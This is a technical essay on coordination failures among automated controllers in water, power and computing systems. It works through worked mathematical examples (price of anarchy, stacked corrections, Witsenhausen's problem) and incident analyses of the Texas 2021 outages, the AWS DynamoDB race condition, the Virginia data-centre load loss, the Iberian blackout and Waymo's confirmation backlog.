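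In one example, two roads connect the same towns. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes an hour if every driver uses it and half an hour if half of them do. Because the short road is never slower, every driver takes it and spends an hour travelling. If half of the drivers took the long road, the average would fall to 45 minutes, the lowest possible. Letting drivers choose for themselves therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it could be. That ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any network where delay rises in a straight line with traffic, however large the network.

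Adding load to real equipment often does more harm when the equipment is near its limit. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study users who divide their work among fast and slow computer servers. Each user minimises its own waiting time, and as a result the fast servers get too much work and the slow ones too little. The average response time at a server is 1 divided by its spare capacity. If a server can handle 100 jobs a second, raising its load from 50 to 51 lengthens the response time by about 2%, but raising it from 98 to 99 doubles it. Kishor and Niyogi prove that under some traffic conditions the price of anarchy grows without bound. The theorem is about queues, but operators should expect a similar danger wherever a line or channel is nearly full.

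There may also be more than one equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos describe users who split the cost of a connection equally. Suppose ten users share an old line that costs 10 in total, and a new line would cost 1.1. Each user pays 1 now and would pay 1.1 after switching alone, so all ten stay, although each would pay only 0.11 if they all switched. Somebody only has to propose the switch, because no user would gain by leaving the new line. In the shared supply, a proposal to draw 3 each would not hold without some further measure, such as a price on each unit. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (2020) proves for a related class of games that the equilibrium achieves the best total when the prices are right.

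### Two set points for one reservoir

Controllers with different goals can also work against each other without either of them taking more than its share. Suppose a flood controller opens a gate to hold a reservoir at 5 m, while a supply controller runs a pump to hold the same reservoir at 6 m. They are equally strong: each moves 2 cubic metres of water per second for every metre between the actual level and its own set point. At a level *h* between the two, the net flow into the reservoir is

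2 × (6 − *h*) − 2 × (*h* − 5) = 4 × (5.5 − *h*)

The level therefore settles at 5.5 m, with the pump adding 1 cubic metre per second and the gate letting the same amount out. If no other water enters or leaves, an operator could switch both off and the level would stay at 5.5 m. Both controllers would be as far from their set points as before, but without the electricity bill, so this too is a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition.

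If one controller is stronger, the level settles closer to that controller's set point. With a pump three times as strong as the gate, the level would settle at 5.75 m. Many industrial controllers also respond more strongly the longer a deviation lasts. If both controllers work this way, the level stays near 5.5 m for a time while the pump and the gate move more and more water. The reservoir can look steady for hours before the pump or the gate reaches its limit and the level moves to the other's set point.

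### Corrections that add up

Even when both controllers have the same set point, together they can still drive the level away from that set point. Suppose each one measures the deviation accurately and corrects by 1.2 times that amount. If the level is 10 cm too high, one controller working alone lowers it by 12 cm, leaving it 2 cm too low. The next correction leaves it 0.4 cm too high. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the level soon settles.

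If two such controllers act at once, they lower the level by 24 cm, leaving it 14 cm too low. The next step leaves it 19.6 cm too high, and the one after that 27.4 cm too low. Each step now multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the swings grow until a gate reaches the end of its travel or water spills over the dam.

For *n* controllers that each correct *k* times the deviation *d*, the next deviation is

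*d* − *nkd* = (1 − *nk*)*d*

The deviation dies away only if 1 − *nk* lies between −1 and 1, which requires

0 < *nk* < 2

With *n* controllers, each one's correction therefore has to be less than 2/*n* times the deviation. A single controller that corrects for the full deviation removes it, but two such controllers turn a level that is 10 cm too high into one that is 10 cm too low, and back again indefinitely. A better gauge would not help, because both readings were right. Testing either controller alone would not reveal the fault, because the safe size of a correction depends on how many other controllers are correcting the same deviation.

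The corrections add up whenever one controller acts before its own gauge shows the effect of the other's action, even if they act at different times. On a long canal, where a change at one gate takes hours to reach the next, the second controller could act long after the first and still double the correction.

Hammond and colleagues class such feedback loops as a risk factor because they can arise whatever the systems' goals are. Their examples come from markets, where records are good. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices for a biology textbook in response to each other until both listed it at $24 million. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs bought and sold at high speed. Later studies concluded that the programs worsened the crash but did not cause it. For critical systems, Hammond and colleagues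 suggest limiting the number of interacting programs, the size of their updates, or the number that update at the same time. The first two limits correspond to *n* and *k*.

The shared supply also creates a feedback loop. If the other controllers together draw one unit more than at equilibrium, a controller's best response is to draw half a unit less. When all *n* controllers respond at once, each step multiplies the deviation in the total draw by −(*n* − 1)/2, which is −0.5 for two controllers, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) recounts the same pattern in Cournot's game, in which two firms settle, three oscillate steadily, and with four or more the equilibrium is unstable.

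Suppose four controllers each start by drawing 2.5 units, slightly above the equilibrium of 2.4. In the next three rounds each draws 2.25, 2.63 and then 2.06, and the swings grow until all four alternate between 0 and 6. When each draws 6, the total is 24, twice the amount at which water becomes worthless. Liu and colleagues prove that with a straight-line price and no negative quantities, simultaneous best responses always end either at an equilibrium or in a two-step cycle like this one. The total gain of 23.04 in the table is therefore what four controllers would get if they settled at the equilibrium, which they may never do. Roughgarden and Tardos similarly warn that a guarantee about equilibria is much more convincing when there is reason to expect the players to reach one.

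### The same goal with different information

Two dams stand on separate rivers that join above a town. Their controllers share one goal, to keep the town dry. A storm is coming, and each controller needs to release 100 cubic metres per second to make room for it. The channel through the town can carry 150. Either release would be safe alone, but together they flood the town. This is miscoordination, and a message between the controllers would prevent it. Since they share a goal, neither has any reason to send a false message.

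Miscoordination can also occur when systems follow incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on US driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment was small and used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. An operator who buys controllers from two vendors could still have the same problem if, for example, one controller treats a missing reading as zero and the other keeps the last value.

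Choosing rules in advance is harder when the controllers can't exchange messages. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with only two decisions in which nonlinear rules can outperform every linear rule. A linear rule makes the correction a fixed multiple of the measured or estimated deviation. Engineers already knew that a linear rule is best for a single controller with all the available information, provided that the system responds in proportion to its inputs, the random errors follow a bell curve, and the penalties for deviations and corrections grow with their squares. It was natural to expect the same for two controllers.

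The problem can be set on a canal with two gates. The water level starts at a random deviation from its target, typically about 5 cm (the standard deviation). The upstream controller measures this exactly and may correct it, at a cost. The downstream controller then makes a free correction, but its gauge has a typical error of 1 cm, and nobody tells it what the upstream controller measured or did. Both controllers are meant to minimise the average of

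0.04 × (upstream correction)² + (final deviation)²

With linear rules, the lowest average cost is 0.96. One way to achieve it is for the upstream controller to do almost nothing and leave the work to the downstream gate. The error in that gate's gauge then remains in the level.

The two controllers do much better if the upstream one moves the level to exactly 5 cm above or below the target, whichever is nearer. The average penalty for these corrections is 0.40. Because the gauge's error is only 1 cm, the downstream controller can almost always tell which of the two levels the water is at and cancel the deviation. The total penalty stays at about 0.40, less than half that of the best pair of linear rules.

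Under this rule, the upstream controller sometimes makes the level worse, turning a deviation of 1 cm into 5 cm. A controller built only to keep its own stretch of canal near the target would never do this, yet doing so lowers the total cost because the downstream controller can infer from the new level what to correct. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) describes each action before the last one as both regulating the system and shaping the signal that the next controller receives. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) similarly attributes the two-level rule's advantage to signals that are easier to tell apart.

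Rules with more than two levels can do better still, but nobody has found the best pair. Zhu and Başar state that the literature contains no closed-form solution even for two controllers. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020), in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, calculate pairs in which each rule is the best reply to the other. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, even though the two controllers share a single goal. Improving one controller at a time can stop at such a pair even if a better one exists.

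Witsenhausen's result disproves only the expectation that linear rules are always best for a linear system with bell-curve errors and squared costs. It can't support a general argument against decentralised control, though it is sometimes taken as one. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) mentions a variant that keeps the information each controller has but changes the cost, and there linear rules are optimal. They are also optimal in a class of problems that Ho and Chu identified, in which, if one controller's action affects a later controller's measurements, the later one knows everything the first used to choose that action.

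The problem also becomes easy once the controllers share their measurements. Zhu and Başar prove that the penalty the controllers are trying to minimize falls to zero if each later controller receives the earlier readings. On the canal, the upstream controller would leave its gate alone and send its exact reading, and the downstream controller would cancel the deviation. A working data link is therefore better than even the best signalling rule. Signalling through the water would also be unwise on a real canal, because rain or a leak between the gates would alter the message.

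### When local optimisation does no harm

Plenty of controllers run side by side without trouble, and an operator who tried to coordinate every pair would waste a lot of effort. Local optimisation is safe when the coupling is weak enough. Suppose two controllers draw from separate supplies with a small connection, so that a unit is worth 12 minus the controller's own draw and minus *c* times the other's draw. Each controller's best draw becomes 12/(2 + *c*), while the best joint plan is for each to draw 6/(1 + *c*). Comparing the total gains gives

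price of anarchy = 1 + *c*²/(4(1 + *c*))

With full coupling (*c* = 1) this is 1.125, as before. With *c* = 0.1 it is about 1.002. Because *c* is squared, reducing the coupling to a tenth reduces the loss to less than a fiftieth, and a coordinator is unlikely to be worth adding.

Weak links add up, however. For *n* controllers, (*n* − 1)*c* takes the place of *c* in the formula. Eleven controllers with *c* = 0.1 therefore lose the same proportion as two that are fully coupled. The corrections to a water level follow the same pattern. If a fraction *c* of each correction spills over into every other controller's level, the levels settle only when

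*k* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) < 2

At *k* = 1.2 and *c* = 0.1, two controllers together settle but eleven together do not, so testing the eleven in pairs would not reveal the problem.

Coupling also changes with the weather. Switching off one power line barely affects dispatch on a mild day, but affects it far more in a windstorm, when several other lines are already off. The relevant value of *c* is therefore its value on the worst day on which both systems will be running.

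Smaller steps can partly make up for strong coupling. *Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (2010) analyses a version of the shared-supply game in which each player moves part of the way towards its best response. If the four controllers that swung between 0 and 6 moved halfway each time, every step would multiply their total draw's deviation from equilibrium by −0.25, and they would settle at 2.4 units each. They would still gain only 23.04 out of a possible 36.

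Separating the controllers' timescales has a similar effect. If each controller acts only after its gauge shows the full result of the other's correction, then a correction of 1.2 times the deviation multiplies the deviation by −0.2, and two controllers are as stable as one. This works only when they have the same set point. If two controllers take turns, and one always brings the reservoir to 5 m and the other to 6 m, the level will rise and fall by a metre for as long as they run.

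Taking turns does not make the shared supply efficient either. Liu and colleagues note that Cournot's firms reach equilibrium when they adjust at different times, because theirs is a potential game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines this as a game with a single quantity that rises exactly when the player who moves improves its own result. For two controllers drawing *x* and *y*, one such quantity is

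12(*x* + *y*) − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*

Every improving move increases this quantity, which is highest when each controller draws 4, for a joint draw of 8. The total gain is highest at a joint draw of 6, so the controllers' improving moves lead them to draw more than the amount that maximizes it.

Local decisions are safest when the local objectives add up to the system-wide objective and each controller's action affects only its own part of the sum, as with two reservoirs on unconnected rivers, each with its own customers. Both conditions matter. In the shared supply, the local gains add up to the total, but the controllers still lose 4 of the 36 because each one's draw lowers the value of the other's water.

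An operator could instead reward each controller for the total gain. Neither would then benefit from drawing too much, but they could still fail. If both start at 0 and respond at once, each calculates that 6 more units are needed and draws them. The total is 12, the water is worth nothing, and both go back to 0 at the next step. If they take turns, whichever acts first draws 6 and the other draws none. The total gain is then 36, the best possible, but either the city or the farms get no water.

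## Recognising a coordination failure

When several systems go wrong at once, control-room staff see symptoms such as falling pressure, multiple alarms and power cuts before they know the cause. They have to work out whether one component broke and brought others down, or whether systems that all worked as designed did harm in combination. Replacing a broken pump fixes the first kind of failure, but replacing parts will not stop two working dams from flooding a town by releasing water at the same time.

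In a coordination failure, the harm comes from the way several systems' actions combine. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) similarly calls behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and no single part explains it. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, for example, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller and the other obeyed its collision warning system. A coordination failure differs from a cascade, which *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes as a local failure, compromise or wrong decision involving AI that spreads to other systems through their dependencies.

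An operator can tell a coordination failure from a cascade by replaying the records. Staff compare how each system responded to the readings and commands it received with how its designers intended it to respond. If one system departed from its design and the rest of the damage followed from that, the incident was a cascade. If every system did what its designers intended and the harm still occurred, it was a coordination failure. Most large incidents contain some of each, so staff have to repeat the comparison at every step.

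Five incidents between 2021 and 2025 show how to recognise a coordination failure. The published accounts of four of them describe only conventional automation and human decisions. Learned systems were central only in the fifth, which involved robotaxis in San Francisco.

### Two shortages that feed each other

Two sectors that supply each other can make each other's shortages worse. In the records, the shortages seem to alternate. A power cut comes first, then gas deliveries drop, and some hours later gas-fired power stations lose output.

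This happened in Texas in February 2021. The state's gas-fired power stations need fuel from wells and processing plants, many of which run on electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, published the findings of their joint investigation in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

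On the night of 14 February, power stations froze or ran short of fuel faster than control-room staff at ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, could make up the loss. When demand exceeds supply, a grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz. ERCOT ordered the first cut to customers' supply, of 1,000 megawatts (MW), at 1:20 a.m., but more stations failed and the frequency kept falling. It stayed for more than four minutes below a level at which, after nine minutes, automatic relays would have disconnected another 17,000 MW of generation. By 2 a.m., ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW, which brought the frequency back to normal. The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died during the storm.

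The cuts probably prevented a total blackout, but they also took power from the gas industry. ERCOT decides how much demand to cut, and local power companies decide which circuits to switch off. The companies' plans protected hospitals and police stations, but not most of the gas production and processing facilities in the investigators' survey. The state's form for requesting protection excluded "field services", which may have deterred gas producers from applying. ERCOT did not foresee that its orders would reduce the fuel supply to the power stations it was trying to keep running.

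Let *G* be the gap between demand and supply, and let *g* be the generation lost, through the gas supply, for each megawatt of demand cut. A cut of *x* then narrows the gap by only *x* − *gx*, so closing it requires

*x* = *G*/(1 − *g*)

Closing a 1,000 MW gap takes a cut of 1,111 MW if *g* is 0.1 and 2,000 MW if *g* is 0.5. If *g* reaches 1, no cut is large enough. Pipelines hold some gas in reserve, so the generation disappears only after a delay, and staff may conclude that a cut has worked before its full effect arrives.

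The inquiry does not give a value for *g*, and the evidence suggests that the cold caused most of the damage. Of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems, 60% were already in difficulty before the first cut. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the decline in gas production (21.5% in another passage of the same report), but storms also brought down power lines, and the investigators could not separate the effect of those outages from that of the cuts. At gas processing plants, loss of power accounted for 15% of the decline on 14 February, before any cuts, and 21% on 17 February. The increase is a rough sign of how much the cuts added.

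The investigators might have separated the causes if everyone's records had started the day at the same hour. Gas companies count their day from 9 a.m. and the grid uses the calendar day, so the gas data could not be divided into the hours before and after the power cuts began. To catch this pattern early, an operator needs a chart that shows how much gas is reaching each power station and whether the circuits that power its gas suppliers are on or off.

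An even simpler measure, available before the winter, was the megawatts of generation whose gas suppliers were on circuits that the local companies planned to cut. Ten years earlier, an inquiry into a cold spell in February 2011 had named power cuts as one of three main causes of lost gas production, but the lists of circuits to cut did not reflect this finding.

The manual cuts were so large that they weakened another safety measure. Power companies in Texas keep at least 25% of demand on circuits that disconnect automatically if the frequency plunges. As the manual cuts grew, the companies ran short of other circuits and had to disconnect some of these manually, so they were no longer available for a sudden emergency. The gas shortage also affected water pumping. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to pumping stations and nursing homes.

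Two power companies in a neighbouring grid avoided the problem by calling the gas companies during the storm, then either leaving those companies' circuits on or checking that they had generators. Texas has since required this sort of preparation by law. Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021, created a committee to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also requires rules for protecting critical gas facilities, provided the facilities have prepared for bad weather, and at least one practice power cut each summer and winter.

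### An old instruction that replaces a new one

When several programs can write to the same setting, an old instruction may arrive after a newer one and replace it. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program finishes last. It appears in the records as a setting that returns to an earlier value, or goes blank, although nobody ordered the change.

A race condition disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large provider of rented computing, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS explains the fault in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. Programs reach it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, which returns the numerical address of a working machine.

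A program called the Planner regularly made a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, looked for new lists and put them into use. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that the service could survive losing one. Before starting, an Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and after finishing, it deleted lists that were much older than its own.

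Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was unusually delayed. After it made its check, and while it was still working through the addresses, the Planner issued many newer lists and a second Enactor put one of them into use. The delayed Enactor's check was now out of date, so it wrote its old list over the new one. The second Enactor then deleted the old list during its clean-up, which removed every address for the database in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

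Each program followed its instructions, so this part of the outage was a coordination failure. AWS had added the extra Enactors for reliability, but if only one had been running, no other copy could have overtaken it. Engineers traced the problem to the address records within 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

The knock-on problems lasted almost 12 hours longer. The system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that the requests timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers cleared the congestion by limiting new work and restarting machines. By then, there was a backlog of network settings for new servers. Some servers entered service before their settings arrived,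 failed a health check and were removed from service, then returned when they passed the next check.

Most of these later problems were a cascade, since they followed from the loss of the database. But the health checks caused a new coordination failure within that cascade. The checking program correctly reported that it could not reach the new servers, and another program correctly removed them, even though many of them were healthy. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal to get them back.

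Two measurements would have exposed the race. The first is the number of the list in use, if every list is numbered. This number should never go down, and a drop should raise an alarm before any clean-up runs. The second is the time between an Enactor's check and its last write, which had to become unusually long for the outage to happen. A safer design repeats the check at the moment of each write and refuses the change if a newer list is already in place. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the race before turning them on again.

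Amazon's account of the AWS outage mentions no learned component, and the same failure could happen at a dam. Suppose a reservoir program sends a gate schedule over a slow radio link, then sends a revised one by another route after the forecast worsens. If the old schedule arrives last, the gate will operate on the earlier forecast. The outage can't tell us how often this might happen on a river, but it shows that checking an instruction's age when it is sent is not enough.

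### Many sites that react in the same second

Separately owned systems can behave as one very large system if they follow the same rule and receive the same signal. Control-room staff see a sudden step in the total as dozens of sites change in the same second.

Data centres in Northern Virginia did this at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges. The line's protection cut the power, then tried to restore it three times from each end in case the fault was temporary. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more voltage dips. Six dips occurred in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

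Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during a voltage dip. With batteries, the building usually returns to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But many data centres also count dips, and typically three within a minute switch the whole site to its backup supply until somebody reconnects it by hand. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand lost in total, about 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

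Apart from the arrester, everything worked. The line's protection cleared each fault properly, and the data centres protected their computers. Grid planners had prepared for losing a large power station, but not for losing so much demand at once, which raises frequency and voltage. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and staff lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it.

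A shared rule can make large simultaneous losses much more likely without changing the average loss, so the danger does not show up in averages. Suppose a region has 100 data centres of 15 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of disconnecting from the grid during a fault. The average loss per fault is 15 MW whether or not they respond independently. If they do, the chance of losing ten or more at once is less than one in a million. If they all follow one rule and see the same voltage dips, there is a 1% chance of losing all 1,500 MW.

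The most useful measurement before the event would have been how many megawatts would disconnect under each rule. Only the data centres' owners had this information, and NERC's investigators learned of the counting rule by talking to them. During operation, grid staff can compare demand just before and just after every fault, as NERC recommends, because small simultaneous drops may give warning of a large one. Data centre staff would probably not notice, because the effects on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log, as Power Magazine points out.

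NERC also advised grid companies to consider these losses when setting the timing of automatic reconnection. Leaving more than a minute between each pair of attempts would have kept the count below three, but the line would have taken longer to return after a temporary fault. The longer gap would not have helped sites with flywheel systems, which typically stay off the grid after a single dip until staff switch them back.

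The problem has since grown. According to PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, the same area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected in response to a single fault. Their combined disconnection raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.)

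Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for such sites by the end of 2026. Those standards will not yet specify which dips and surges a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC is expected to add those requirements in 2027, three years after the event it reviewed.

### Settings that don't add up to enough support

Some grid services, such as voltage control, come from many plants acting together. A grid can run short of voltage control even though each plant keeps to its own settings. When this happens, the records show the voltage drifting towards its limit or swinging more widely, while the displays at individual plants look normal.

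Alternating-current equipment controls voltage with reactive power, which moves back and forth between the equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and one that supplies reactive power raises it. Before the blackout of April 2025, many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, exchanging reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage was.

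Suppose ten such plants each produce 100 MW and absorb 20 units of reactive power, for a total of 200. If all ten halve their output, they absorb only 100 units and the voltage rises, even though every plant is still at its correct setting. Plants that responded to the voltage instead would absorb more reactive power as it rose.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the first generators disconnected at 12:32 and that the collapse took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

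ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on 20 March 2026. The panel found no single cause and instead listed oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, different practices for regulating voltage, rapid reductions in output, disconnected generators and an uneven ability to stabilise the grid.

These factors allowed a coordination failure to turn into a cascade. A plant disconnects when the voltage is high enough to damage its equipment. Any reactive power it was absorbing then stays on the grid, and the lines that carried its electricity are more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage, which pushes the next plant closer to its own limit. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another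 as the voltage rose.

People still disagree about who was responsible. In a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations blamed a lack of voltage control and said renewables had been "not legally allowed to participate". PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), others saw the blackout as a reason to doubt Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, a view the government rejected.

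The Spanish government's own inquiry, in June 2025, faulted both the grid operator's planning and conventional power stations that had controlled voltage less than the rules required. If that is correct, some components did fail, and the fixed settings at wind and solar plants left too little support to compensate. The expert panel's work does not settle who should pay, as its purpose was technical analysis and learning, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

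An operator could have checked for the shortage by estimating how much more reactive power all the connected plants would absorb if the voltage rose by, say, 1%. Adding up the plants' capacities overstates this amount, because a plant on a fixed setting will not use its spare capacity. The operator also needs readings from the low-voltage network. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes small solar installations that are sensitive to high voltage even when the main grid's voltage is acceptable. Many of them disconnected that day. Spain has since changed its procedures to let renewable plants help control the voltage.

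### A fallback that depends on scarce help

A fallback mode is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when it loses data, communication or permission to act. Stopping and requesting help from a person is a common one. This works well when one machine needs help, but if hundreds need it at once, they wait in a queue and may block the people and vehicles around them.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to continue. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also said that the cars sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The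 company suspended the service during the outage.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its operation was smaller. An invented fleet shows why they stopped working at scale. Suppose there are 500 cars and ten staff, each of whom can answer 30 requests an hour. On a normal day a car needs help once every ten hours, so the fleet sends 50 requests an hour and the staff can answer 300. In a power cut, each moving car asks three times an hour. The staff can still answer only 300 requests, which is enough to keep

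300 ÷ 3 = 100 cars

moving. The other 400 are stopped, and a car waits about 80 minutes for an answer. Doubling the fleet to 1,000 would leave the number of moving cars at 100 and put 900 in the queue.

The traffic lights went out in a cascade from the substation. The queue of requests was a coordination failure, because each car's request was reasonable but there were too many of them. The cars used learned driving software, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, and fixed-rule machines with the same instruction to stop and ask would have formed the same queue. Waymo had an interest in how people understood the event.

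The warning signs are a rising number of unanswered requests and the increasing age of the oldest one. A better test is to calculate, before any emergency, how many requests would arrive if every machine entered its fallback mode in the same hour, and compare that with how many the staff can answer. Waymo addressed this problem by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. That reduces the number of requests, whereas hiring more staff would only let the operator handle more of them before a queue forms.

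Water and power systems have the same weakness. Edison's few mobile generators could not have covered all the critical facilities in its November 2024 shutoff. The data centres in Virginia that needed staff to reconnect them stayed off the grid for hours. A fallback can also fail to start. During the AWS outage, the company's support site was supposed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. The system kept responding but gave invalid answers, so the bypass never began and customers could not open support cases.

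### What conventional automation can show about AI

| Incident | First fault | Responses that combined | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | Frozen power stations and gas facilities | Power cuts and the loss of gas supply | None reported |
| AWS, 2025 | None; one program ran late | Writing and deleting address lists | None reported |
| Northern Virginia, 2024 | Lightning arrester | Line reconnection and rules for counting dips | None reported |
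| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | No single fault | Voltage settings and protective disconnection | None among the listed causes |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Substation fire | Requests for help from a shared staff | Driving software |

The incidents without learned systems are good evidence that AI controllers can fail in these ways, because a shared supply, a late message or a common rule causes the same damage whatever program sends the commands. We can infer little from them about how often AI controllers would fail, or whether they would do better than the equipment they replaced. For example, a learned controller might learn that gas pressure falls after a power cut if its data included both.

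AI would make some of these patterns harder to diagnose. In Virginia, the investigators could ask for the rule about three dips in a minute because an engineer had written it. A learned controller may have a similar threshold that nobody chose, and its owner would have to find it by simulating dips and watching the response. If many sites bought the same model, they could share the threshold without their owners knowing. Thapa and colleagues warn that common models can create paths between infrastructures that do not appear on a map of the physical links. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which AI trading programs on a power grid all act the same way at the same time.

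Diagnosing such a failure takes records from more than one organisation. For each command, an AI controller's log should include the time on a shared clock, the readings the controller used and their age, the model version, and whether a fallback mode was active. Without the age of the readings, investigators could not tell whether the controller made a poor decision or a good one based on conditions an hour earlier.

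## Choosing a coordination structure

When several controllers' combined actions cause harm, an operator needs a way to coordinate them. A central optimiser can calculate every action, or a hierarchy of coordinators can divide the calculation into layers. A coordinator is a person, program or market that adjusts the decisions of several controllers. A market can set a price and let each controller respond. Controllers can also exchange messages as peers, without a coordinator.

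These structures differ in how much data the owners must share, how quickly they produce a decision, and what happens when a link fails. They also differ in whether separate owners could accept them, which often decides the choice. In the river valley, each system belongs to a separate organisation, and none can give the others orders. Most of the evidence on coordination comes from mathematics, simulations and design proposals. Prices are the exception, because electricity markets already use them and keep detailed records.

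### Central control and shared plans

Model predictive control is a common method for a central optimiser. At each step, the controller uses a model of the equipment to predict the results of different sequences of actions. It selects the sequence with the lowest total penalty that stays within the equipment's limits, but carries out only the first action. Then it takes new measurements and plans again.

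Suppose a reservoir has room for 20 more units of water, and its gate can release at most 10 an hour. The forecast shows no inflow for two hours, then a storm that brings 25 units an hour for two hours. If the controller waits for the storm before opening the gate, the reservoir gains 15 units an hour, or 30 in all, and overflows by 10. A predictive controller uses the forecast to calculate this and opens the gate an hour before the storm, which makes room for the extra 10 units.

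One controller with a model of the whole valley could plan for the dams, power stations and pumps together. In principle nothing can do better, because it takes every interaction into account. If the link to one site failed, that site could follow the rest of its last plan for a few steps, but a failure at the centre would leave every site without a coordinator. The centre would also need every owner's measurements, limits and goals. Venkat, Rawlings and Wright argue in *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control* that for most networks the main obstacle to central control is organisational rather than computational, because the owners would have to share so much.

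One compromise is for each owner to keep its own predictive controller and share its plans with the others. Each controller repeatedly works out its best plan given the others' latest plans and sends out the result. The controllers of the shared water supply did this, and they either settled on drawing too much or never settled. *Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Pannocchia, 2019) notes that there is no general guarantee that the exchanges will settle. If they do, they reach a Nash equilibrium, and the resulting control has not been proven stable.

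In *Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2008) simulated a grid with four areas, each with a controller that adjusted generation to correct the frequency and the flow of power to its neighbours. Demand simultaneously rose by 25% in one area and fell by 25% in another. When the controllers shared plans but kept separate objectives, the generation set points in those two areas jumped repeatedly between their upper and lower limits, and the grid became unstable.

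The researchers then gave all four controllers the same objective, a weighted sum of the four separate ones. With one exchange of plans per step, the grid was stable and the total penalty was within 26% of a central controller's. With five exchanges, the penalty was within 4%.

Sharing plans with separate objectives worked better in a simpler simulation with two areas. The grid remained stable, and the penalty was about 18% higher than with a shared objective. Conventional automatic generation control took more than 400 seconds to restore the flow between the two areas, compared with about 100 seconds with the shared objective. Venkat and colleagues made the disturbance unrealistically large to test the controllers' limits. On a real grid, a change of that size would trigger emergency measures such as cutting off power to customers.

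Controllers that share an objective can still overshoot together if they respond at the same time, as in the shared supply. Venkat and colleagues avoid this by having each of *M* controllers move only 1/*M* of the way towards its newly calculated plan. Two controllers drawing on that supply, starting from zero, would each calculate 6 units and move halfway, to 3. Their joint draw is then 6, which gives the best possible total of 36.

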